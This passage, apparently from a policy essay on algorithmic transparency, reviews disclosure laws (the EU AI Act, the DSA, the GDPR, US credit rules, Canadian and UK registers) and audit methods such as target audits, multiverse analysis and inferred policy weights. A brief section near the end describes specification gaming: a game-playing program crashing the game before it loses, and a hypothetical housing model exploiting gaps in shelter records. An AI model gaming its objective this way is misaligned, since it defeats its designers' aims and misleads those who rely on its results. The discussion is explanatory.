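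This test is reasonable but hard to apply, because outsiders often can't tell whether experts are skilled and fair without examining some of their decisions. New York's bail judges had plenty of training and experience, and the case for leaving them alone looked strong until researchers compared their decisions with a model's predictions.

Nguyen's argument is also much stronger for expert work that the public can't easily understand, which is his main concern. He accepts that transparency will usually be appropriate for political leaders. Deciding that further homelessness should make up half of a housing score requires a view about which harms matter most, and ordinary people can understand and dispute that view without expert training. Nguyen's argument therefore gives an agency little reason to keep its weights secret, though it gives a better reason to let a caseworker act on an impression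 of one tenant without proving it to the public.

Nguyen thinks that experts lose less when they have to explain themselves only to other experts. An agency could ask experienced caseworkers from elsewhere to review a sample of the decisions where its staff overruled the score. These reviewers might understand why a tenant's calm voice was worrying, but they might also share the caseworker's prejudices. The agency would still need to check which groups of tenants benefit from these exceptions.

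## What disclosure laws require and what they reveal

A disclosure law determines who an organisation must inform, whereas an agency that asks caseworkers from elsewhere to review its decisions can choose its own audience. The law may require an organisation to send a file to a regulator, explain a decision to the person it affects, or publish an entry in a public register. These duties also differ in what the organisation must state, whether it must give reasons, and whether anyone who reads the disclosure can act on it.

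### Documentation for European regulators

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, comes closest to making organisations write down their value judgements. Its strictest rules for permitted systems cover "high-risk" uses, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. The provider, usually the company or agency that develops the system, has to prepare technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to state "what the system is designed to optimise for" and describe its key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". It must also explain why the performance measures suit the system and report how accurate the system is for particular groups.

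If these rules had covered the American hospital software, its maker would have had to disclose that the program predicted medical costs and explain why. Allegheny County's housing department would probably have had to explain why further homelessness makes up half of its score.

A provider could still leave a lot out. The annex explicitly mentions only the trade-offs a provider makes to meet the Act's technical requirements. A provider must document a choice between need and benefit only if it is a "key" design choice, and the provider first decides what is key. The team at CarCorp never debated the ethics of its target, so it might not have listed the choice of target. A provider that sells a score may also not know what threshold its customers will use.

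According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the documentation is mainly meant to demonstrate compliance and to inform national authorities and the organisations that use the system. Rejected job applicants and journalists are not among the intended readers.

Nobody has to produce these files yet. In 2026 EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards for providers weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one standard. The rules will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, there will be little evidence on whether providers give real reasons or stock phrases.

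### Explanations for users and applicants

Article 27 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. An online platform must set out the "main parameters" of its system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. It must name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily.

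This duty to give reasons for weights is rare. But a platform can describe the inputs and say little about the aim. A video site could truthfully explain that it relies most on what a person has watched before, because viewing history best predicts what they will watch next. It might not mention that it ranks videos to maximise viewing time rather than, say, how satisfied people feel afterwards. A strict regulator could argue that viewing time is itself one of the main criteria, but Article 27, unlike Annex IV, doesn't explicitly require disclosure of the objective.

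The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the firm might comply by showing how far different personal data would have changed the result.

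The ruling is more useful to someone whose file contains a mistake than to someone who objects to the rule itself. A customer who learns that another €200 of monthly income would have secured the contract knows where the threshold is, but not why the firm put it there.

O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, describes the rules under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific main reasons, and the regulations suggest that more than four are unlikely to help. One accepted method is to pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. The applicant might read "limited credit experience", but wouldn't learn how the lender defines a bad loan or how many good borrowers it will turn away to avoid a bad loan.

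Even so, the duty may affect how lenders design their systems. An officer at one lender told an interviewer that developers have to ask themselves whether they are comfortable telling the world what they rely on. That is a good question to ask about inputs, but the lender can avoid asking it about the target and threshold because neither appears in the letter.

### Public records in Canada and the UK

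Since 2019 a Canadian directive has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for their automated decision systems, a questionnaire whose score places each system in one of four impact levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards. Departments are supposed to publish the results, but many can't be found. The Starling Centre at Western University tracked 303 automated government tools in Canada and found a public assessment for only 4%, though the directive may not cover all 303. In November 2025 the government added a public register of its AI systems.

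UK government policy requires central departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. The template, called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, includes fields for why the department uses the tool, what alternatives it considered, how staff use the results, and how people can appeal. So a department has to justify having the tool, but not each choice inside it, such as a weight or a threshold. No law sets a fine for a vague answer.

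| Duty | What the organisation must state | Who gets the answer | Must it give reasons for the design? | Who can act on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | What the system optimises, key design choices, accuracy for groups | Authorities and organisations using the system | Yes | Authorities |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters of a recommender system | All users | Yes, for the importance of each parameter | Regulators, and users where the platform offers a choice |
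| GDPR right of access | How the system used a person's data to reach a result | The person, on request | No | The person, data protection authorities and courts |
| US credit rules | Main reasons for a refusal | The refused applicant | No | The applicant and regulators |
| Canadian impact assessment | Risks and safeguards | The public | For a few answers | The department, and peer reviewers for some systems |
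| Canadian AI register | A description of the system, its data and its expected results | The public | No | Nobody in particular |
| UK transparency record | How and why the department uses the tool | The public | For having the tool | Nobody in particular |

No duty in the table requires a full statement of the design, with reasons, to be given to an audience that includes the people it affects. Under the duty that requires the most detail, the information goes to officials, while a refused applicant gets an explanation of one decision.

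### What Canada's register leaves out

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian register, from 42 federal organisations. They counted the answers in the main fields, then read the descriptions and noted what departments wrote about data, uncertainty, staff training and human judgement. One researcher did the first round of labelling and the team settled disagreements by discussion, so another team might have labelled some entries differently. The study examines how departments describe their systems, so it can't show how well the systems work.

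About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Roughly a fifth use personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries don't specify the data. Departments often wrote about saving time or clearing backlogs, but rarely explained how staff learn to use a system or to recognise when it has failed. Many entries for software that classifies or summarises documents don't mention that it could make mistakes.

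Das and colleagues list fields for the system's users, developer, capabilities, data sources and results, among other things. None is for a target variable, a weight or a threshold. A department could therefore fill in every field honestly without disclosing a value judgement.

One entry in the register describes Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. According to the entry, the tool works across several datasets so that they are "properly indexed, identified, scored, and ranked". It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system listed.

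A "fuzzy" search looks for records that nearly match, so someone has to decide how close a match must be. A looser setting will find more wanted people whose names an official has misspelt, but it will also flag more innocent travellers with similar names. This may happen most often to people whose names have several English spellings. Someone also has to decide what makes a traveller "high-risk", including whether a suspected cheese smuggler should rank anywhere near a suspected gun smuggler. The quoted description doesn't specify how close a match must be or what counts as high-risk.

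The register also gives almost no information about how officers use the flags. A reader can't tell whether a flag suggests screening or requires it. In Allegheny County, that difference affected how much harm a wrong score could do.

The border agency may have good reasons to keep the exact settings secret. It could still publish who chooses them and which mistakes it considers worse.

A short description can be more useful than this. Another federal department has employment insurance software that works on "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". This description nearly specifies a target variable. A claimant who read it could ask how sure the software has to be before staff skip a recalculation, and what happens to someone whose payment should have gone up.

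Some tools may be missing from the register. Immigration officers have used a program called Chinook since 2018 to process visa applications more quickly. It condenses each file, and lawyers have complained that the resulting refusals are generic and ignore the evidence. Das and colleagues found no entry under that name. The immigration department says that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel, not AI, and that it doesn't make decisions. Even if that is true, a summary can change a decision by leaving out the applicant's best evidence. A register limited to "AI" can therefore miss value judgements built into other software.

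### A visa system with a published assessment

The same immigration department has published an impact assessment for a different tool, used on visitor visa applications. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official documents with what applicants wrote on the discussion site Reddit. The tool sorts applications by complexity and can decide automatically that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules. Only officers can refuse an application, and they make the final decision on each one without knowing the rules the tool uses.

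The assessment contains 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. Only nine of the risk questions ask for a long written explanation. The department's answers put the system at level 2, or moderate impact, and rated its effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The assessment mentions tests for bias, but much of the supporting material isn't public. The assessment also gives little detail about which facts the model uses or what makes an application complex.

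A peer review by Canada's National Research Council gave more detail. It identified the model as a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and discussed how to handle the small share of refusals among the cases. This suggests that the model learned from officers' past decisions. If so, its designers judged those decisions a good enough guide to who should get quick approval.

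The reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex models. The department replied that it had kept decision trees because they were easier to explain. Its reason for this trade-off is on record because an expert asked about the alternative. O'Shaughnessy describes similar guidance from US bank regulators, which advised banks to document their assumptions and to have each model challenged by independent staff with enough influence to get it changed.

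To study the applicants' side, Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums in September 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and the researchers closely read the three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. Applicants were trying to work out the rules from each other's results. One said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa because of his finances, although he had C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours, and asked, "Is this not enough?" Others wondered whether a US visa would speed up the process, or compared their waits with the official estimate, which one user said had risen from about 210 days to over 390.

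These posts can't show what the sorting tool did, because officers, not the tool, decide on refusals, and delays have many causes. People who post may also have had more trouble than most. But the posts do show applicants trying to find out what the department counts as enough, which the assessment doesn't explain.

They also point to a value judgement in the assessment itself. The tool speeds up routine cases, so people with complicated ones benefit least, yet the assessment treats the system's effects as moderate and reversible. One applicant was pregnant and wanted her parents with her when the baby arrived in November. If their visas came in January, the department could say it had reversed the earlier refusal, but they would still have missed the birth.

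### How record-keeping changes an organisation

Every disclosure duty depends on staff writing things down, and staff may behave differently when they know someone will check. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. They recruited participants through an online platform and asked about record-keeping in general, not about one law.

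Of these people, 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, mostly for the better. One said colleagues had become more serious about documenting what mattered. But 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade the records. In one case, people made mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

Chappidi and colleagues call this kind of effect *accountability capture*: an organisation rearranges work so that the work can be recorded, and people then change their behaviour in response. They give the example of companies that track office attendance through badge swipes. Some employees responded by swiping in, having a coffee and going home. Amazon then counted a visit only if it lasted at least two hours.

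The survey can't show how common such behaviour is in public agencies, because it relies on self-reports from a small group, most of whom had five years' experience or less. It does suggest that organisations keep records mainly for themselves. The most common purposes were to monitor or improve performance (74%) and to check that the system worked properly (65%). Only 11% said anyone outside the organisation had ever queried or challenged their records.

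Records of this kind help find faults, but they show why a target was chosen only if someone wrote down the reason, preferably at the time. Annex IV requires the responsible people to date and sign test reports, but not the rationale for design choices. A provider could choose a target because the data were cheap and come up with a more respectable reason later, when preparing the documentation.

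### Would disclosure help people cheat?

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the risk of people gaming the system justifies withholding information much less often than organisations claim. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions all hold: the proxy is loose enough for undeserving people to satisfy it, the disclosed information concerns something people can change, changing it is worthwhile for them, and the change improves their score without making them more deserving.

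Suppose a charity wants to hire people who are committed to community service. If it favours anyone who has volunteered for ten hours, publishing the rule will attract people who give up one weekend to get the job. If it looks for ten hours a week over five years, hardly anyone will fake it. The second rule is more accurate and harder to game, and Cofone and Strandburg think more accurate rules are usually harder to game. They allow for exceptions, such as when police identify gang members very accurately by watching who visits a hideout, but the gang could ruin the method by meeting somewhere else.

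The people a system assesses can't game its objective or training data, because the designers choose both. A patient who learns that a hospital's software predicts medical costs can do little except object. Exact weights and thresholds are riskier to disclose. If a visa office approved anyone with C$2,000 in the bank, applicants could borrow the money for a day, which would meet all four conditions. The office could reasonably keep that figure secret, but the risk of gaming wouldn't justify hiding what its model predicts.

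People try to guess the criteria even when they are secret. On Reddit, visa applicants advise each other to show that they own property and to include letters from their employers. Das and colleagues warn that guessing at the criteria may encourage some people to misrepresent their circumstances. Guessing also favours applicants with ordinary cases, who can easily find someone to copy.

Publishing criteria can even correct mistakes, because a qualified person whom a crude rule would reject may be able to supply the missing evidence. Cofone and Strandburg therefore think gaming is a poor excuse for hiding a very inaccurate system, which will reject many qualified people. Moderately accurate systems are a harder case, because sometimes the best rule an organisation can afford is one that people could game if they knew it. It may then make sense to show the details only to an oversight body.

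Cofone and Strandburg don't want the organisation to make that decision alone. They treat it as an agent acting for the public, and agents can have their own reasons for secrecy, such as hiding bias or careless work. They propose that organisations first disclose, for different groups, how often the system makes each kind of mistake and how its decisions are distributed. These figures don't help anyone cheat. If they look bad, the organisation would have to justify them or reveal more.

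This is a practical first step, but it could have missed the problem with the hospital software, because the software's cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. The distribution of places would also have looked fine. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study and 17.7% of those the software selected automatically.

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. Cofone and Strandburg measure mistakes against "ideal" criteria for the decision, but people often disagree about what those criteria should be. They acknowledge that the available data may not measure what society cares about. Since they also think that organisations can usually disclose the objective safely, the obvious remedy is to publish it next to the error rates. Readers could then see that the hospital software predicted costs accurately, and ask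 why it was designed to predict costs.

### Trade secrets

Companies also object that disclosure would let competitors copy their work. The public has some interest in preventing this, because a company may not pay to develop a better system if its rivals can use it for free. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this reasoning doesn't apply when a government agency builds its own system with public money. It is also weak when an agency orders a custom system, because the contract can pay for the development. They report that New York City officials gave trade secrecy as one reason for not disclosing how the city's school admissions lottery works, although the school system has no obvious competitors.

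The objection is more convincing for a product that a company sells to many customers. Even then, secrecy may last longer than the company needs to recover its costs. Competitors can buy most products and take them apart, but a decision system stays inside the organisation that uses it, and outsiders see only scattered results. That organisation may also be the only one with the data needed to build a similar system.

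Secrecy can also reward the wrong kind of innovation, because buyers often can't tell how good a decision system is, even after years of using it. For example, when the Society of Actuaries judged hospital programs by their cost predictions, it gave companies little reason to look for a better target than cost.

A company can often disclose what its model predicts without revealing how the model works. Cofone and Strandburg imagine that Amazon has a perfect model for identifying good engineers. Amazon might not want Google to know how the model works, but Cofone and Strandburg think it could safely disclose the data, the data's sources and the labels, which are the recorded outcomes the model learned to predict. The labels would show what Amazon means by a good engineer, which a rejected applicant might want to dispute.

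The target itself may sometimes be a trade secret. A lender might discover an early sign of financial trouble that its rivals have overlooked, and train its model to predict that instead of missed payments. The Court of Justice dealt with this kind of conflict between secrecy and disclosure in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The company therefore does not judge its own claim, but the customer has to rely on an official to notice that the target might be worth disputing even if the firm's calculations were correct.

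## Ways to test and document the choices in a system

An official who learns what a company's system predicts still has to judge whether that target suits the decision. To help with this, an organisation can record its designers' reasons, compare the target with what it wants to know, rebuild the system with different choices, or work backwards from past decisions to the weights they imply.

The philosopher Rune Nyrup distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help explain what each method offers. *Epistemic transparency* means telling people how uncertain a result is and what supports it. *Retrospective value transparency* means telling them which values led the designers to a choice. *Prospective value transparency* means telling them how the choice is likely to affect things they care about, and which values would justify it, whatever the designers' own reasons were.

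The analyst who picked a 12-month window because her records were annual could honestly report that no value judgement influenced her choice. A family that narrowly missed getting help would learn more from seeing who would get help under a different window than from reading her report.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Main kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | Designers who explain their choices | An account of goals, alternatives and reasons | Retrospective |
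| Target audit | Scores, and a second measure of what the organisation wants | A comparison of people with the same score | Prospective |
| Multiverse analysis | Data, code and a list of reasonable alternatives | Results for each combination of choices | Epistemic and prospective |
| Inferred weights | Past decisions, and estimates of how much each person would benefit | Weights that fit the decisions | Prospective |

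### Recording the reasons

Many efforts to make software accountable focus on explaining how a model reaches its results. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that this leaves out why the designers chose the model's rules. They discuss a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors could tell this was misleading because they knew that asthma patients tended to reach hospital sooner and that staff treated them faster. But if the model had linked survival to skin cancer, doctors would have had no obvious way to tell whether the link was a mistake or a discovery.

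Even a model that makes sense can serve a bad purpose. A lender could use an accurate forecast of missed payments to find reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods and charge them more than their risk justifies, and studying the forecast would not reveal this.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want designers to record which values and practical limits shaped the problem, how these affected the model, and how its results feed into decisions. For a credit score, designers would first record whether the lender wants to avoid missed payments, make the most profit, or lend to people whom others overlook. They would then explain how that aim led to the target, such as the chance of default or the expected profit from each applicant, and how the lender uses the result. One lender might automatically reject anyone with more than a 50% chance of default, while a credit union might ask a loan officer to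 review everyone between 40% and 60%. The organisation could publish this record, or hand it over only in a lawsuit or an audit.

A *Reward Report* is a similar document for *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and others, proposes it as a companion to datasheets, which describe a system's data, and model cards, which describe how a finished model performs. Before launch, designers would set out what the system optimises, how they intend it to perform and how it performs in tests. Designers need to pay this attention to the reward because reinforcement learning responds to feedback automatically, whereas engineers often adjust an ordinary predictive model by hand.

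Such a record should also include a choice described by Laufer and colleagues: how engineers handle optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly. They may simplify the problem or accept an answer that is close to the best. Some methods guarantee, for instance, at least half of the best possible value. The invented city can prevent 65 evictions in a hundred rounds by helping B and C. A method with that guarantee could instead recommend helping A and C, which prevents only 35, because 35 is more than half of 65.

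Allegheny County's housing score is an encouraging case because the department later reversed a choice that the 2020 report had explained. But one case can't show that writing down reasons leads designers to make better choices in the first place.

The method fails when the recorded reason isn't the real one. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* uses a distinction between *motivating reasons*, which actually lead someone to act, and *justifying reasons*, which support the action. A politician who owns a nursing home company might vote to expand health benefits for the elderly because it will make him money, but publicly cite gaps in their care. The public reason may be good, and people can assess it without knowing about the company, though they would probably want to know about the company too.

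An organisation could ask its designers for both kinds of reason. It could also keep a dated list of the targets the team rejected, along with any test results, because such a list is harder to invent afterwards than a respectable explanation.

### Comparing the target with the aim

After the health-cost case, some of the same researchers turned their approach into a procedure that other organisations can follow, published as *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021). The organisation first lists every algorithm it uses, including simple scores that staff may not think of as algorithms. For each one, someone writes down the *ideal target*, which is what the algorithm should predict given the decision it informs, and the *actual target*, which is what it does predict.

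The actual target can be hard to find. In the playbook's worked example, the head of a health team says that the software predicts "risk". Only the developer's promotional material shows that it predicts costs.

Sometimes the difference between the two targets is obvious once they are side by side. A clinic may want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but its software predicts who will miss one for any reason, including lack of transport. A hospital may want to know whether a patient can manage alone at home, but its score measures only physical mobility. If two patients walk equally well, the one who can afford help may manage better.

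To test whether the mismatch matters, the auditor then sorts people into bands by score and compares groups within each band on the best available measure of the ideal target. If Black patients are sicker than white patients in the same band, they have to be sicker to get the same help.

Obermeyer and colleagues applied the procedure at the emergency department of a large academic medical centre. Nearly every emergency department in the US uses the Emergency Severity Index to decide whom to see first. The index combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of how many resources the patient will use. The medical centre worried about the prediction, because patients with equally urgent conditions may use different amounts of care depending on their race or insurance.

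Experienced doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and data scientists translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The index was much better at catching these conditions in white patients than in Black patients. The playbook doesn't give the size of the gap.

The team also had to decide which errors mattered most. They concentrated on missed emergencies, because a first assessment takes little time and staff can send someone back to the waiting room afterward. In the health-cost case, by contrast, every place given to the wrong patient was unavailable to a sicker one.

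The second measure may have the same flaw as the first, as a count of diagnoses does when some patients struggle to get care. The playbook recommends comparing several measures, and sometimes collecting new data. One organisation wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar, but many people had never been tested. It trained a model on those who had, and planned to send kits for home testing to the untested people with the highest predicted risk.

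New data can't always solve the problem. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, decision-makers often care about what would happen if they acted differently, and records of actual events don't show this. If the invented city ranked its households by risk, an auditor could see that the top two gain the least from help. In a real city, she would first need estimates of how much each household gains.

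The audit also depends on who defines the ideal. Doctors and nurses wrote the list of emergencies, and patients might have added severe pain. A system can pass the audit even if the organisation names the wrong aim or only one of several.

### Building every reasonable version

When psychologists found that many published results didn't hold up, some developed *multiverse analysis*. Researchers make many small choices when they prepare data, and often no option is clearly correct. The method repeats the analysis with every reasonable combination of options, so readers can see which conclusions depend on which choices.

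The invented city can do this by hand. Suppose its staff disagree about how much weight to give risk, and about whether to use the original figures or rescale the risks and reductions so that the highest risk and the highest reduction both equal 1.

| Weight on risk (λ) | Who gets help, original figures | Who gets help, rescaled figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B and C | B and C |
| 0.3 | B and D | B and C |
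| 0.6 | A and B | B and D |
| 0.9 | A and D | A and D |

Household B gets help in six of the eight versions, so most of the differences between versions don't affect it. Few council members would think to ask about the choice of scale, but it determines whether C or D gets help when the weight is 0.3, and whether A or D does when the weight is 0.6.

In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted the method to study the fairness of predictive models. They used US census data on people under 65 with incomes below $30,000 to predict who had public health insurance. They identified nine design choices, including whether to use race and sex as inputs, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to train, and where to set the threshold. Combining the options gave 61,440 versions of the system.

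For each version, they measured how much its errors differed between racial groups. They calculated the share of insured people in each group whom the model correctly identified, and the share of uninsured people whom it wrongly labelled as insured. The score was the largest gap between any two groups on either measure, from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

The scores for the gap between groups covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were only weakly related to accuracy, which ranged from 42% to 72%, so a designer could often have reduced the gap without making the predictions much worse. But a model with a score of 0 isn't always useful, because a model that gives everyone the same answer also has no gap between groups.

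The most important choice was how to split the data into training and test sets. Designers can do this completely at random, or keep the proportion of each race or of insured people the same in both sets. This choice alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness scores, its interaction with the threshold for another 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. Whether the model could use race or sex wasn't in the top ten by itself, though people would be much more likely to argue about it.

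Simson and colleagues then left each model unchanged and varied how they tested it. An evaluator might combine all minority groups into one, leave out small groups, or use data from one city. Across 28 combinations of such choices, the fairness scores of 94.5% of the models varied by at least 0.9. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 in the fullest test and a perfect 0 in the most flattering one. A company could publish the flattering score without stating anything false, a practice Simson and colleagues call *fairness hacking*.

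These ranges probably exaggerate how differently the models treat people. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data. If the test data includes only three insured members of a group and the model misses all three, its success rate for that group is zero. That result can determine the fairness score, which depends on the largest gap between any two groups. How the data is divided affects which of these few people are in the test data. But a multiverse analysis can reveal when a fairness score depends on too few people to be a good basis for reassurance.

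The analysis can be done without testing every version. A random 1% of them, or about 600, was enough to identify the most important choices almost perfectly, although it was much worse for ranking the minor ones.

A more serious limit is that the results cover only the options someone thought to include. All 61,440 versions predicted the same outcome. If a hospital ran the same analysis on software that predicts medical costs, but didn't add another target, it could build thousands of versions without discovering that the choice to predict cost was the problem.

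The analysis also can't show which version is right. Household B appeared in six of the eight versions, but that count depends on which weights the staff listed. If they had listed more weights above 0.8, B would have appeared less often, so the count doesn't mean there is a 75% chance that B deserves help.

### Working backwards from decisions

An outsider may know only what a system decided, and the same decisions can fit more than one rule. Suppose she learns that the invented city helped B and D. If the city added risk and reduction with a weight of λ on risk, λ was between 0.2 and 0.5. If it rescaled the figures first, λ was between a third and two thirds. The city may not have used a weight, because a rule that reserves one place for a household with a risk of at least 70% can also select B and D.

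A programme may put one group first because its members benefit more or because the programme gives their gains more weight. If a family in one group gains 10 units from a grant and a family in another gains 5, the programme could count the first family's gains at only 60% of their value and still rank it higher, since 6 is more than 5. Researchers who know how much each family gains can start to tell these explanations apart. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) develops this reasoning much more fully.

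They tested the method on PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and gave poor families about 197 pesos a month, then worth about $20. The government had randomly chosen 320 villages to start in 1998, while another 186 waited until 2000. By comparing the two sets of villages, the researchers could estimate how the money affected different kinds of household. They then assumed that the programme valued helping household i at

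wᵢ × (a + b₁Δ₁ᵢ + b₂Δ₂ᵢ + b₃Δ₃ᵢ).

The three Δ's are the estimated effects on the household's consumption, its children's missed school days and its children's sick days. The b's are the weights on those effects, and a is the value of giving the money regardless of those effects. The weight wᵢ is how much the household counts, which can depend on its income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. A computer searched for the weights that best explained how the programme had ranked 7,767 households.

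| Household characteristic | Effect on priority in the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 1999 ranking | Weight implied by the 2003 ranking | Weight preferred by residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +0.61 | −0.17 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Higher income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| One more member | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.42 | −0.07 |

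A positive figure means higher priority or more weight, and small figures are roughly proportions, so +0.10 means about 10% more. The programme gave indigenous households much higher priority, but this alone does not show favouritism, because they also gained much more from the money. After adjusting for this, the ranking implies that their gains counted for about 17% less than other households'. If the programme had counted everyone's gains equally, indigenous households would have ranked even higher.

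The 2003 figures come from a later version of the scoring formula, and the residents' figures come from a survey of 429 people. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) calls such a comparison a *value audit*. It suggests that a charity could run one on a proposed vaccine policy before a public hearing, without the government's permission. In Mexico, the audit found a mismatch, because residents wanted to favour indigenous households slightly. Following the residents' preferences would have changed who got the money, but would have altered the programme's average effects only a little.

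The method can also show how a ranking compares with a programme's official aims. PROGRESA's documents emphasised children's health and education as well as poverty, but effects on health and schooling accounted for less than 1% of the value implied by the ranking. Consumption accounted for about 45% and simply giving the money for about 55%. Families chose how to use the money, and in this model a low weight can mean that officials were content to leave those choices to parents, so it doesn't prove that they neglected children.

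The finding that the programme valued indigenous households less depends on the model's assumptions. The main model assumes that a 10% increase in consumption is equally valuable to any household. The implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive if every extra peso counts the same instead, or if the researchers use only whether a household qualified and not its place in the ranking. In both cases the weight is still much smaller than the ranking suggests. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that indigenous households' priority largely reflects how much they benefited, but not that the programme definitely valued them less.

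Another assumption is harder to check. To separate the weights on households from the weights on effects, the researchers need a characteristic that changes how much a household benefits but didn't itself give officials a reason to help. They use details of family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or men over 55. If officials did want to help families with older men, that preference could show up in the model as a concern about consumption. Something similar happens if officials could see need that the data don't capture.

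Even if the assumptions hold, the weights may not reflect what anyone intended. PROGRESA's designers classified households as poor by their income per person, then used other characteristics to approximate that classification. They may never have discussed how much an indigenous family's gains should count, or may have expected gains different from those the experiment found. The inferred weights show which values would justify the ranking. People can ask officials to defend those values or change the ranking without proving what the designers intended in 1997.

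### Effects that nobody foresaw

Nyrup thinks recording designers' values works best for problem formulation, the step that turns a vague goal into an exact one. Designers usually know what they were trying to achieve and can explain why they preferred one target to another. He thinks these records work less well for the risk of error, because the data may contain biases the designers don't know about.

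The cases only partly support him. At CarCorp, a good record would have shown that the team replaced its original question with an easier one about credit scores. But the recorded reasons would have been cost and missing data, not anyone's view of what was fair to borrowers. A list of the targets the team rejected would have been more useful than any statement of values.

Britain's liver score is a harder case for Nyrup. In formulating the problem, the developers counted only five years of survival, for the honest reason that they lacked longer follow-up data. A young patient given that reason wouldn't have learned from it that the limit put her at a disadvantage.

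Designers can also record some judgements about error. A child welfare agency can state before launch that it considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Nyrup accepts that designers can build such weights into a system. But designers can't record effects they haven't noticed, such as how the way they divided their data affects fairness. Nyrup gives this as a reason why records of motives fall short. It also applies to problem formulation, so whether the designers foresaw an effect matters most, whichever part of the system it came from.

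The hardest effects to foresee come from *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way its designers didn't want. Nyrup describes a program that learned to play a computer game and found a bug that let it crash the game just before it lost. Another system, meant to identify dangerous skin lesions from photographs, learned to look for rulers because doctors had more often placed one beside the malignant lesions.

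Housing software could do something similar. If a city rewards its software for reducing the number of tenants who later appear in the city's shelter records, it might learn to offer money to tenants who are about to leave the city, because they never appear in those records even if they become homeless elsewhere. A Reward Report written before launch would list fewer shelter stays as the goal, which looks sensible, and the designers could describe their motives honestly without mentioning the problem.

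The other methods might not catch it either. A multiverse analysis would miss it if every version used the same shelter records. A target audit would catch it only if it used a measure of homelessness that includes people who have moved away. An analyst who inferred weights from the software's decisions, and who had thought to include plans to move, would find that the city seemed to care most about people who were leaving. That explanation would be wrong, but it might be strange enough to make someone investigate. The city could also phone a sample of the tenants a year after helping them and ask where they were living.

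## Letting affected people set or contest the objective

A tenant who answers that phone call could also tell the city what she thinks its spending should achieve. The city might turn her answer into a weight in the formula, or treat it as advice and decide for itself. It could even let a group of residents decide.

### Building a rule from people's choices

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff chose where each load went, often by convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would share the food more evenly. But sending more of it to poor areas could mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to balance the two.

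*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year-long project in which people involved in the service built the rule themselves. The 23 participants included the three staff members who matched donations, along with donors, volunteers and employees of the organisations that received the food. They compared options two at a time, as in the US lung-allocation exercise, but the options were whole cases instead of abstract goals. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The organisations differed in up to eight respects, such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food.

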